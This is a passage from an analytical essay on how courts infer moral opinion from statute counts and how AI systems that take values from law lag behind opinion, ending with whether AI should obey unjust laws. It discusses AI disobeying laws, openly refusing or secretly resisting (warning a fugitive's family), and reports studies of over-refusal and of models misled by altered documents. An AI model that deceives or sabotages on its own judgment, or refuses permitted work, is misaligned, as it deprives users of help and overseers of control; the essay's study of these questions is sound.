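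In *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, Louisiana argued that the trend supported its law. Its legislature had made child rape a capital offence in 1995, and five other states had followed. Six states in 13 years was faster than the five in about 16 years that had helped to decide *Roper*. The Court replied that the slow change in *Roper* had added to an already large number of states, while six was a small total. It also refused to count five pending bills, at least two of which had failed since the parties filed their briefs.

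Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), argued that an earlier Supreme Court ruling had kept down the number of states with a death penalty for child rape. *Coker v. Georgia* (1977) had barred the death penalty for the rape of an adult woman, but some of the opinion referred to rape in general. Alito thought many legislators had concluded that a death penalty law for child rape would be pointless. The majority answered that *Coker* had repeatedly specified adult women and that several state courts had read it correctly, though it admitted some confusion in the lower courts. If Alito was even partly right, the justices were treating an effect of their earlier ruling as independent evidence of public opinion.

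### New laws on child rape

*Kennedy* should have made such laws even less attractive, since no state could carry out an execution under them. No state passed one for 15 years. Then Florida did in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024, followed by Idaho, Oklahoma and Arkansas in 2025 and Alabama and Mississippi in 2026. Oklahoma was one of the six states that already had such a law when *Kennedy* was decided, but that law covered only repeat offenders. *Redefining Cruel and Unusual Punishment*, in the Campbell Law Observer, notes that the new one covers first offences.

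Several sponsors openly wanted the Court to reconsider. The senator behind Florida's bill said it was designed to challenge precedent, according to ABA Journal's *Florida cases seeking death penalty for child sex abuse could test precedent*. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama enacts death penalty law for child rapists* (2026) reports that Matt Simpson, who sponsored Alabama's law, had the same goal and also argued that the justices would take notice if more states passed such laws. So at least one sponsor was trying to increase the number of states with these laws as well as start a test case. A Mississippi legislator said the White House had suggested his state's law as part of a national effort. That law says the crimes it covers "violate all standards of decency held by civilized society", which echoes the Court's own test.

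Supporters, including a group of state attorneys general, then cited the new laws as evidence that there was no true national consensus, according to Legal Newsline. In the summer of 2026, Joshua Divine, a federal judge in Missouri, made a similar argument while sentencing a man to 20 years for receiving child sexual abuse material. Divine wrote that at least six states had passed new laws in three years, and that the Court in *Kennedy* had said standards could change within 15. Vega (2026) observes in *Judge tests 'evolving standards of decency' doctrine* that a test based on society's progress towards decency must allow for punishments becoming harsher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Is Time To Revisit Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2026) welcomes Divine's opinion but rejects the idea that the Constitution's meaning depends on what states do.

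If all six of the older laws remain on the books, 12 states have authorised the death penalty for child rape. That is 24% of all states but 44% of the 27 that still have a death penalty. Scalia preferred the second denominator, which would again help supporters of harsher punishment. Part of the rise in that share since 2008 came from other states abolishing the death penalty. Even if no new laws had passed, the original six would have gone from 17% of death-penalty states to 22%.

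The new laws are still some evidence of moral opinion. Simpson called child rape "the worst of the worst offenses", and there is no reason to doubt that he meant it. The Alabama House approved his first bill by 86 votes to 5 in 2025, which suggests that few members feared a reaction from voters. But members bore less responsibility than usual for their votes, because nobody could be executed under the bill unless the Supreme Court overruled *Kennedy*. Mississippi's law provides that if *Kennedy* stands, a prisoner sentenced to death will automatically receive life without parole instead.

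No case had produced a ruling on *Kennedy* by the summer of 2026. Florida prosecutors had sought death sentences in only a few cases and had obtained none, according to fladeathpenalty's June newsletter report, *The 18th Circuit's first capital sex case*. In May, one Florida prosecutor announced a case that he thought could overturn the precedent, with a trial tentatively set for September (WFTV, *State Attorney Seeks Death Penalty Against Accused Child Rapist*, 2026). In August, a man awaiting trial in Palm Beach County petitioned the Supreme Court in *Ford v. Florida* (2026), citing the Eighth Amendment.

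If the Court reconsiders *Kennedy*, the number of states may matter less than what the justices think of counting them. Three of the four dissenters in *Kennedy* are still on the Court, and everyone in the majority has left. In May 2026 the Court dismissed an Alabama case about how to identify intellectual disability, which left *Atkins* in place. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Atkins* should be overruled because nothing in the Constitution's text or history supported it (Mother Jones, *Supreme Court leaves rulings on executing the intellectually disabled in place*, 2026).

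### European consensus

In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a 15-year-old whom an Isle of Man court had sentenced to three strokes of the birch. It called the 1950 treaty it applies "a living instrument" and interpreted it by present-day standards, which it took partly from the penal policy of the member countries. On that basis it found the birching degrading. The island's government had argued that local people were not outraged by the punishment. The judges replied that some islanders might think birching deterred crime precisely because it was degrading.

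A European consensus exists, roughly speaking, when most member countries have similar laws on a question. The more of them agree, the less freedom the Court usually gives the others to differ. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), a gay man challenged Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men, which Parliament had not lifted when it changed the law for England and Wales. The Court observed that the great majority of member countries no longer punished such conduct. It accepted that many people in Northern Ireland strongly opposed reform, but ruled against the ban. Parliament changed Northern Ireland's law the next year.

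Nearly thirty years later, the Court gave priority to local opinion in *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010). Two of the three women had travelled to England for abortions that were illegal in Ireland because their lives were not in danger. The Court found that about 30 of the 47 member countries would have allowed them an abortion on request, and it acknowledged a consensus. But it upheld the Irish rule for these two women by 11 votes to 6, relying on the "profound moral views" of the Irish people and on women's freedom to travel abroad. The six dissenters called this "a real and dangerous new departure".

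The judges' evidence of Irish opinion came largely from referendums, beginning with the 1983 vote that put the ban into the constitution. The women offered recent opinion polls, but the Court considered them too limited to show a change. In 2018, 66% of Irish voters voted to remove the ban. This doesn't prove the judges wrong, because opinion may have changed mostly after 2010. But a court that prefers older votes to newer polls, as they did, will tend to notice a change late.

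The European count can also be accurate and still provide little evidence of moral opinion in the country in the dispute. Laws in France and Sweden are evidence of what French and Swedish legislators think. People in Belfast and Dublin did not elect those legislators, so whether the laws should bind them depends on an argument about human rights.

### Unused laws, trends and manipulation

Judges on both courts came to distrust unused laws as evidence of moral opinion. In *Atkins*, the Supreme Court noted that New Hampshire and New Jersey still authorised executions but had carried out none for decades, so legislators there had little reason to exempt anyone. In *Dudgeon*, the European judges noted that the authorities in Northern Ireland had stopped prosecuting men over 21 for private, consensual acts. When the text of a law is misleading, the way officials and juries apply it can therefore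 be better evidence. In *Enmund v. Florida* (1982), for example, the Supreme Court found that only 6 of 362 executions for murder since 1954 had involved people who had neither killed anyone nor hired someone to do it. Rare use is weaker evidence when the crime is also rare, as *Stanford* shows.

Courts also learned that trends in legislation are evidence of moral opinion. If laws follow opinion late, opinion in some states will have changed before their statutes do. Multiplying the rate of change by the typical delay gives an estimate of how many. In the roughly 15 years before *Atkins*, 18 states banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, or 1.2 a year. With an assumed delay of ten years, opinion in about 12 more states would already have favored a ban, for a total of 30. The same calculation for the death penalty for child rape in 2008 adds about five states to the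 six that already allowed it, which is still far short of a majority. This justifies the Court's interest in the direction of change better than its own reasoning did, though the ten-year delay is a guess.

The calculation fails when applied to the latest laws. Six states that were not in the 2008 count have joined in about three years, or two a year. A ten-year delay would imply another 20, for a total of 32, but only 27 states have a death penalty. The estimate depends on legislators gradually catching up with their voters, but some of these legislators were coordinating to influence a court.

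The count of statutes became less informative once it could decide cases, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A developer who took an AI system's values from statutes would give legislators a similar incentive to pass laws for their effect on the system. A court could discount laws whose sponsors say they passed them to affect the count, but sponsors would then learn to keep quiet about their reasons, and the court might discount a sincere law because of one careless speech. Polls and jury verdicts are harder for legislators to manipulate.

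Judges can manipulate the count too. Mascetti accuses the Supreme Court of choosing whichever evidence supports the result it prefers, and the record gives her some support. The Court refused to consider polls in *Stanford* but cited them in *Atkins*. It also left states without the death penalty out of its count in *Stanford* but included them in *Roper*. The second change may have corrected a mistake, as the majority said, but that explanation would be more credible if the justices had decided which states to count before they knew which side the decision would help.

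## How outdated law becomes error in an AI system

When the Supreme Court counts statutes, it counts the ones in force at the time. An AI system that takes its values from law may instead rely on the text in its training data, some of which may be decades old.

### The sequence of delays

Each step between a change in moral opinion and its effect on an AI system can add to the delay. Legislators change the law some years after opinion changes. Courts, lawyers and journalists then write about the new law, but most of what they wrote about the old one stays in circulation. A developer trains an AI on the accumulated text, and people go on using the AI while opinion keeps changing.

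In the simple model of delay, when opinion rises by 2 points a year towards complete freedom, the law settles 20 points behind. Suppose opinion reaches 70 in 2030, so the law stands at 50. That year a developer trains an AI on equal amounts of legal text from each of the previous twenty years. The text dates from 2020 on average, when the law stood at 30. If the AI absorbs the average position of the text, it starts out 40 points behind opinion. By 2035 opinion has reached 80, and if nobody has retrained the AI, it is still at 30 and the gap has grown to 50 points.

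| Source of delay | Years | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Law follows opinion | 10 | 20 |
| Legal text in the training data is old | 10 | 20 |
| People use the AI without retraining it | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

More generally, if opinion rises by r points a year, the law follows after d years, the training text has an average age of a years, and u years have passed since training, then:

error = r(d + a + u)

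A system that looks up current law avoids the second and third delays in the table. In 2035 it would find the law at 60, an error of 20 points. Checking only once a week would add at most 0.04 points to that error. The difference would matter even more if opinion stayed at 80, because the law would gradually catch up and the lookup system would move with it. The AI from 2030 would stay 50 points behind for as long as people used it.

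These figures are only illustrative. Companies now replace their leading chatbot models within months, but an AI built into a tax office's software could easily last five years.

The most doubtful assumption is that an AI averages what it reads. A lawyer who owns several editions of a textbook uses the latest one. If an AI did the same, the older text would add no delay, and the error in 2035 would be 30 points.

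### Evidence from language models

Language models do badly on laws that changed after their training data ended. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used a language model to write questions about amendments to German statutes, and legal experts threw out the bad ones. In one of the 115 questions about recent amendments, a tenant uses email in February 2025 to object to the end of his lease. An email has been enough since January 2025, but before then he would have needed a signed letter.

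They put these questions to two models whose training data ended before the amendments. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome and with fully correct reasoning.

| Source of current law | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
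| Statute database filtered by date | 83% | 46–50% | 83–87% | 50–51% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a correct outcome can be a lucky guess. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 questions when it had no source of law, as its instructions allowed, while ChatGPT-5.1 declined none. A third language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

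Looking up the law clearly helps, especially when the database returns only the version in force on the relevant date. Even then, about half the answers contained faulty reasoning. Both models are old, and newer ones were probably trained on text about these amendments, but they will have the same trouble with future amendments.

When the law changed before training, models can make the opposite mistake and apply the new law to a case that the old law still governs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected almost 52,000 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021, but the older statutes usually still govern earlier events. If a dispute over a guarantee signed in 2016 reached court in 2023, the judge would normally apply the old law. Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts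 from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied and in which version.

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under the older statutes. In most of their errors, they applied the Code where the old law governed. They had evidently learned the old law, because they correctly identified the statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time. A short reminder to consider the timing of events raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from under 15% to about 50%.

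A lawyer would find this a serious fault, but it is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants an AI to reflect present values. It suggests that new law in the training data can outweigh old law, in which case the 20 points from old text would shrink or disappear. But the Civil Code was a huge reform of 1,260 articles, and people had written about it for years before the developers trained these models. The repeal of a forgotten offence might get one paragraph in a newspaper, and an AI could easily miss it.

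There is weaker evidence that old judgments can outweigh a newer statute. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. A 2018 amendment had made it easier to get a court order forcing the other side to carry out a contract. On ten questions about that amendment and related law, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Each got one fewer right than on its worst set of ten questions about established law.

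John and colleagues suggest that the large number of older judgments may have led the chatbots to wrong answers, though they acknowledge that their test can't establish the cause. A difference of one question in ten could easily be due to chance. Some errors also had nothing to do with old law. For example, the amended statute requires 30 days' written notice before a buyer hires someone else at the seller's expense, but Perplexity gave a made-up period of seven days.

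All these studies test legal answers, so none would reveal an AI that gets the law right but keeps an outdated moral attitude. For example, an AI might correctly report that New York repealed its adultery law in 2024, but advise an unfaithful husband in the tone a divorce court would have used in 1950.

### Limits of looking up the law

Kolt and colleagues suggest a regularly updated database for each jurisdiction, which an AI can search during a task to work out which country's law applies. Such a database can be out of date without anyone noticing. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points out that records of amendments are seldom complete. If nobody has recorded that a new regulation replaced an old one, the old one will look current.

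*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns of a different error, in which a system that holds only current law answers questions about the past with today's law. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) gives the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018 and 31% in 2019. A database that keeps only one version of the article can't return the right rate for both years. Even if it keeps both, a search can easily return the wrong one, because successive versions of an article often differ by a single number. Such errors matter less for learning what people value now, but an AI may also have to advise someone about an old conviction.

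Court decisions are harder to keep current than statutes, because the text of an overruled judgment stays the same. A system that finds both *Stanford* and *Roper* has to recognise that the second overruled the first. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested this kind of reading in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* by giving five models the full text of Supreme Court decisions that had overruled earlier ones and asking which cases each had overruled.

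The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named all the overruled cases correctly 73% of the time. GPT-5 scored 71% overall, but 82% on decisions since 1954 and only 35% on those before 1882. The 35% figure is rough because it comes from just 17 examples. These models were given the text containing the answer, while a system working from a database would first have to find the right document.

Models can also rely too much on what they find. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered legal documents to point towards a wrong answer, for example by changing the date a rule took effect. The models still tended to rely on the misleading material, even though their instructions allowed them to disregard it, and larger models were more susceptible. A mistake in a legal database could therefore override something the AI had learned correctly in training.

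### What updating cannot fix

Even a perfect lookup system, with the "automatic syncing" that Nay describes, would leave the 20 points that come from the law's own delay.

Updating an AI to match current law also brings in reversals as readily as reforms. On the day of *Dobbs*, an AI that inferred American values from current law would have begun to treat abortion as less acceptable, although polls before and after the ruling were almost identical. In the invented example, suppose a court or legislature restored an old ban in 2035 and the law fell from 60 to 20. The lookup system's error would rise from 20 points to 60, while the neglected AI from 2030 would be closer to public opinion, with an error of 50.

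When a legal reversal bans something that used to be allowed, anyone who asks what the law allows needs to hear about the ban at once, even if it is unpopular. Whether the AI should refuse to help someone break the ban is a separate question. But an AI that assumes every new law reflects a change in moral opinion will sometimes be wrong about what people believe.

Looking up the law also helps only on questions the law covers. Current statutes would correct an AI's advice on getting a divorce, but they don't cover whether to invite a divorced uncle's new girlfriend to a wedding, so the AI relies on its training for that. In the worst case, its error could be 20 points on questions the law covers and 50 on the rest.

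### AI advice and public opinion

AI systems teach, advise and help write laws, so they could affect the moral opinion they are supposed to reflect. The discussion so far has covered only cases where opinion changes on its own and the AI either follows or fails to follow.

Suppose a teenager asks an AI whether most people think cannabis use is wrong, and the AI infers from the federal ban that they do. She may then keep any disagreement to herself, as white Southerners who privately doubted segregation did. If many people get the same answer, support for reform will look smaller than it is, and legislators will feel less pressure to act.

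The model of delay can include this effect. Suppose that other influences push opinion up by r points a year, but that advice from AI systems pulls it back towards current law by a share j of the gap:

dM/dt = r − j(M − L)

dL/dt = k(M − L)

Here M is opinion, L is the law and k is the share of the gap that the law closes each year. The gap settles at r/(k + j). With r at 2, k at 0.1 and j at 0.05, it settles at 13.3 points instead of 20, and law and opinion both rise by 1.33 points a year instead of 2. A researcher who compared the AI's values with the polls would find that its error had fallen by a third. But reform would also have slowed by a third, because the AI had moved public opinion closer to the law.

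The effect is worse if everyone takes advice from an AI that nobody retrains. In 2030 opinion stands at 70 and the newly trained AI at 30. If the AI pulls opinion towards its own position at the same rate, the pull is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points a year, which exactly cancels the rise in opinion. Opinion would stay at 70 for as long as people relied on the AI, and the law would eventually reach 70 and stop changing too.

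Nobody knows the real value of j, and it may be close to zero. Lawyers and teachers already explain existing law without stopping reform. The surveys around *Obergefell* also suggest that legal news changes what people think others believe more easily than it changes their own moral views. AI systems could still have a larger effect than individual teachers, because millions of people consult the same few models.

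AI could also slow legal change. If a ministry asks an AI to draft a new criminal code, the AI may copy definitions and penalties from the old one, and busy officials may leave them in. If this reduced k from 0.1 to 0.08, the law's delay would rise from ten years to twelve and a half. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects that AI agents will increasingly write, interpret and enforce law, which could make legal doctrine more "centralized and brittle". He describes a possible "legal coevolution" in which humans and AI agents reshape the law together.

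### The lock-in hypothesis

Lock-in is the lasting entrenchment of one period's values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could cause it by learning people's beliefs and repeating them back. People treat the AI's answer as independent confirmation, although it came partly from them. They become more confident, the AI learns from that confidence, and the cycle repeats.

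Qiu and colleagues first studied this with a mathematical model. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate some unknown quantity. The users make their own observations, but they also learn from the AI, which learns from them. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. The group fails to reach the truth if:

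(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, and everyone eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, and the group becomes confident in a false answer. People can therefore quite heavily discount what the AI tells them and still end up wrong. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee failure.

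They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played the users. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions for the users. The topics came from an online debating forum and included whether population decline would be good for future generations. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, but this may be because language models agree more readily than people do.

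Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. If the feedback loop existed, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn down when a new version arrived, since that version would have learned from more recent users.

Messages became less varied over the year among GPT-4 users but more varied among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned down at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could study. They also followed the most active users individually and found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. They aren't certain why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence preliminary. Less varied messages also don't show that beliefs have become permanently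 fixed.

The study doesn't test whether AI would delay legal reform. Its mathematical model also assumes that there is a true answer, and people dispute whether moral questions have one. The model applies more easily to beliefs about what other people think. If an AI wrongly told everyone that most people disapproved of cannabis, they could all be mistaken about one another's views.

An AI that took its values from law would also create a different feedback loop from the one in the mathematical model, where the AI learns directly from its users. Users' opinions would reach it only after legislators or judges had acted on them. That might weaken the loop, since most changes of mind would never reach the AI, but the AI would also keep repeating the old view until the law changed.

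### Faster legal reform

AI could also speed up reform. Prior and colleagues describe an existing tool, the Statutory Research Assistant, that automates surveys of statutory codes. A legislator could use a similar tool to find every unenforced morals offence in a state, then ask a language model to draft the repeals. An AI could summarise local opinion surveys for politicians who misjudge their constituents. Kolt thinks AI agents could make legal doctrine more malleable as well as more brittle.

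If these tools doubled k to 0.2, the law's delay would fall from ten years to five. With j still at 0.05, the gap would settle at 8 points, and law and opinion would both rise by 1.6 points a year, compared with 1.33 without the tools and 2 with no pull from AI advice. Quicker lawmaking would therefore only partly offset the slowing effect of AI advice on opinion.

Faster drafting helps most when a reform is delayed because nobody has done the work. In the 1960s, New York's legislature had a recommendation to repeal the adultery law but chose to keep the offence. In 2013, background checks on gun sales lacked the votes to pass. Faster drafting would not have changed either outcome. Opponents of reform can also use AI drafting tools. With them, the peers who held up the assisted dying bill could have written thousands more amendments in an afternoon.

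## What an AI should do when a law is unjust

Even an AI that always read current statutes correctly would sometimes have to deal with a seriously unjust law, as American judges did in the 1850s.

### The Fugitive Slave Act

Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a slaveholder could claim a Black person living in a free state as his escaped slave, and a federal commissioner would decide the case. The accused person had no right to a jury or to testify. The commissioner's fee was $10 if he sent the person into slavery and $5 if he didn't. Anyone who sheltered a fugitive risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, and officials could order bystanders to help capture fugitives.

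Some of the judges who upheld the Fugitive Slave Act thought slavery was wrong. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, had ruled in 1836 that a slave became free if her owner brought her into the state. But the US Constitution required states to hand over escaped slaves, and in 1851 Shaw refused to release Thomas Sims, who had fled from Georgia. Sims was sent back to Savannah, where he received 39 lashes in public.

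In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover studied judges who opposed slavery but faced laws that upheld it. They could apply the law, refuse to apply it, resign, or pretend it required something else. Most applied it. Cover found that they tended to exaggerate what was at stake in keeping to the law, to describe their work as more mechanical than it was, and to hold others, such as the framers of the Constitution, responsible for the result. The builders of a strictly obedient AI could offer the same three defences.

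The Act was also valid law by the usual tests. Wisconsin's highest court declared it unconstitutional, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1859. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI unsure of the law might predict how the courts would rule. An AI that did so in the 1850s would have concluded that the law required it to return Sims.

### Obeying every valid law

The main argument for having an AI obey even unjust laws concerns who would choose the exceptions. If a company trains its AI to disregard laws the company considers unjust, the company gains a power over legislation that nobody voted to give it. If the AI chooses the exceptions itself, nobody may be accountable for them.

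O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' values partly for this reason. They give the example of Google's Gemini image generator. In early 2024, Google tried to make it show a wider range of people, and it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many people concluded that the politics of Google's employees were shaping its products. A company would have far more influence if its AI overrode statutes than if it only chose who appeared in generated images.

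People can also be wrong when they follow their conscience. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because same-sex marriage conflicted with her religious beliefs. A judge jailed her for five days, and her deputies issued the licences. If copies of one AI had run all 120 county offices and refused as she did, nobody in Kentucky could have got a licence.

Still, this position would have required an AI to help send Sims back to slavery. Its defenders can answer that humans should repeal such laws, but Congress didn't repeal this one until 1864. An obedient AI would also have made the Act more effective. In 1854 the authorities needed more than a thousand soldiers and militiamen to remove one man, Anthony Burns, from Boston, and the need for such force limited how often anyone used the Act in hostile cities.

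Automation could have a similar effect on ordinary laws. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. The *Proceedings* concludes that there are probably many laws that AI systems should not obey "perfectly".

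### Exceptions for extreme injustice

Kolt and colleagues, citing Cover, would have an AI disobey the law in extreme cases, such as laws that support slavery or genocide. They find it harder to say what an AI should do about a tax law that unfairly takes money from people, and they recognise the risks of letting an AI choose which laws to obey.

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, proposed a similar threshold in 1946, after the Nazi period. He thought that people need legal certainty, so even an unjust statute should normally prevail unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable.

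An AI applying the exception would have to recognise extreme injustice reliably, which is difficult if extreme injustice is rare. Suppose 10 laws out of 10,000 are extremely unjust. An AI that identifies 95% of them and wrongly condemns 1% of the others would reject about 109 laws, about 100 of them by mistake. One could still accept that error rate if returning a person to slavery is more than ten times as bad as wrongly disobeying an acceptable law. A developer could instead replace the AI's general judgment with a short list of exceptions, such as slavery, genocide and torture. But an American legislature writing that list in 1850 would probably have left out slavery.

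O'Keefe and colleagues don't discuss unjust laws in a separate section, but they do limit the duty to obey. They would not necessarily require an AI to follow every law perfectly, and they are open to letting it take some legal risks. They also reject the view that AI agents should never do their own moral reasoning. Their focus on foundational laws would excuse an AI from some trivial rules, but a foundational law can also be unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act, for example, implemented a clause of the Constitution.

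### Human rights as a floor

An AI could instead follow national law unless doing so would violate international human rights law. This leaves less to the company's own moral opinions. One version would start with the rights, such as freedom from slavery and torture, that governments may not suspend even in an emergency under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky (2023) proposed basing AI safety on negative human rights, which require others not to harm or interfere with a person.

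Courts have sometimes held people to such a floor. After German reunification, prosecutors charged former East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape to the West. The guards argued that East German law had allowed the shootings. German courts convicted many of them, relying partly on Radbruch and partly on the 1966 covenant, which East Germany had ratified.

Human rights law can also lag behind moral opinion. The first general treaty banning slavery dates from 1926. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights doesn't mention sexual orientation, and the United Nations committee that interprets it did not find until 1994 that Tasmania's ban on gay sex violated it. A minimum standard for AI based on human rights law would therefore have to change over time, and developers would still have to decide whose interpretation to use.

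### Refusal without resistance

On a more cautious view, an AI may openly decline to take part in something wrong but may not deceive anyone, sabotage the work or secretly help the other side. If a marshal asked it to write a warrant to seize a fugitive, the AI would tell the marshal that it refused, but it would not give him a wrong address or warn the fugitive's family.

Computer scientists have mainly studied AI systems that disobey users, rather than laws. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on "rebel agents", which reject or modify a user's commands when obeying would conflict with safety or moral norms. The same design could cover commands in a statute.

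Open refusal is attractive mainly because it limits the damage from an AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong to refuse, the marshal can write the warrant himself or complain to the developer, whereas people may not notice a deception until it has succeeded. This safeguard weakens once no human can do the work, because the AI's refusal then blocks it. And if the AI is right, refusing may not be enough. Many people would think a human clerk did wrong if he knew the marshal was coming and failed to warn the family.

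Refusal also doesn't help much when an unjust law forbids something. The Fugitive Slave Act commanded people to help with captures, and an AI could refuse to do that. But the Act also banned sheltering fugitives, and an AI could disobey that ban only by helping someone break the law.

### An extreme law and an outdated one

One way to compare the positions is to apply each to the Fugitive Slave Act and to the federal ban on recreational cannabis. Polls suggest that the cannabis ban is out of step with public opinion, but it is far less unjust than the Fugitive Slave Act. For each law, an official might ask an AI for help enforcing it, and another person might ask for help breaking it. The cannabis seller in the table has a state licence.

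| Position | Marshal wants to catch a fugitive | Family wants to shelter her | Federal prosecutor wants to charge a cannabis seller | Seller wants help running his shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey all valid law | helps | refuses | helps | refuses |
| Obey except in extreme injustice | refuses | helps | helps | refuses |
| Human rights floor | refuses | probably helps | helps | refuses |
| Refuse but never resist | refuses | refuses | may refuse | refuses |

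The human rights floor doesn't clearly require or permit sheltering the fugitive, because a duty not to violate someone's rights doesn't automatically include a duty, or permission, to break the law to protect them.

The positions differ on slavery, but under all of them the AI would refuse to help the cannabis seller, so exceptions for terrible laws would do little about the ordinary effects of legal delay. O'Keefe and colleagues' narrower list of laws might do more, since an AI bound only by foundational laws could perhaps help with the shop. But someone would have to decide that federal drug law isn't foundational, and many prosecutors would disagree.

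### Disobedience as a way of correcting law

People sometimes change laws by breaking them. In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She and three other women later sued, and the federal courts struck down the city's bus segregation in 1956. As with the birth control clinic in New Haven, people who broke the law helped bring it before a court. Disobedience can also show legislators how strongly people object, and it makes a law expensive to enforce.

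O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They cite Bart Custers, who argued in 2023 that technology that enforces the law perfectly would impede that development. If an AI had controlled the doors and seating on Montgomery's buses, Colvin might never have been able to sit in the forbidden seat and be arrested. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes a related argument that digital environments should not remove people's ability to disobey, and that digital institutions should recognise civil disobedience.

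One reply is that humans can keep the role of disobeying unjust laws. An AI that obeys the law doesn't stop its user from breaking it, and it can still explain how to bring a test case or draft a repeal bill. Humans may also be better suited to the role. Martin Luther King wrote in 1963 that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. An AI can't go to prison, so its disobedience would not show the same commitment.

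This reply is convincing for an AI that advises private citizens, but weaker if AI systems replace officials. Suppose the government needs 50 officers to carry out an unjust law, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 92%. If copies of one AI with the same 5% chance of refusing do all 50 jobs and always reach the same decision, the chance of any refusal falls to 5%. But the chance that all 50 refuse, which was almost impossible with the human officers, rises to 5%.

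O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in government to refuse unlawful orders, as human officials sometimes do. But a dictator who controls the legislature can change the law first. The Reichstag passed the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which deprived German Jews of citizenship, so an AI that refused only unlawful orders would have enforced them.

Disobedience doesn't always improve the law. White officials across the South defied court orders to desegregate schools, and many of them no doubt thought they were following their consciences. The argument from reform supports leaving people some room to disobey, but it doesn't show that an AI will disobey the right laws.

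### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh. Anthropic notes that human conscience and professional standards serve as a backstop when the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse, and it wants Claude to provide one too. Claude may refuse to help as a "conscientious objector", even when Anthropic makes the request, but it may not deceive or sabotage. Anthropic also tells Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough.

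OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Kolt and colleagues note that it requires models to comply with applicable laws. A 2025 version also told models not to act as an "enforcer of laws or morality", for instance by whistleblowing.

Human rights have a role in both companies' documents, but that role has changed over time. When OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024, it commented that the duty to obey the law would never justify violating human rights. Anthropic based some principles in its original 2023 constitution on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others on Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues point out that the revised constitution no longer incorporates such texts.

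Both companies come close to a rule that a model may refuse to help enforce an unjust law but may not resist it. A model that followed either document would probably decline to help the marshal, and it would not secretly warn the family. The documents differ more over outdated laws. Because Anthropic makes law one consideration among several, Claude has more room to give an obsolete ban little weight. That could make Claude more useful to someone living under such a ban, but its behaviour would be harder to predict and would depend more on how Anthropic trained its judgment.

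### Refusals in practice

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how models respond when a user wants to get round a rule that doesn't deserve compliance. They sorted 34 reasons why a rule might not deserve compliance into four groups: the authority is illegitimate, the rule itself is bad, officials apply it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. One of the 34 is that the rule is obsolete. They combined these reasons with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords.

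Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, then wrote 1,290 requests, including some about fair rules for comparison. In one request, a journalist working under an authoritarian government's censorship wants help. Automated checks removed cases where a moderate, impartial observer would not immediately see the injustice, and cases where the user's method, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse. Two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases.

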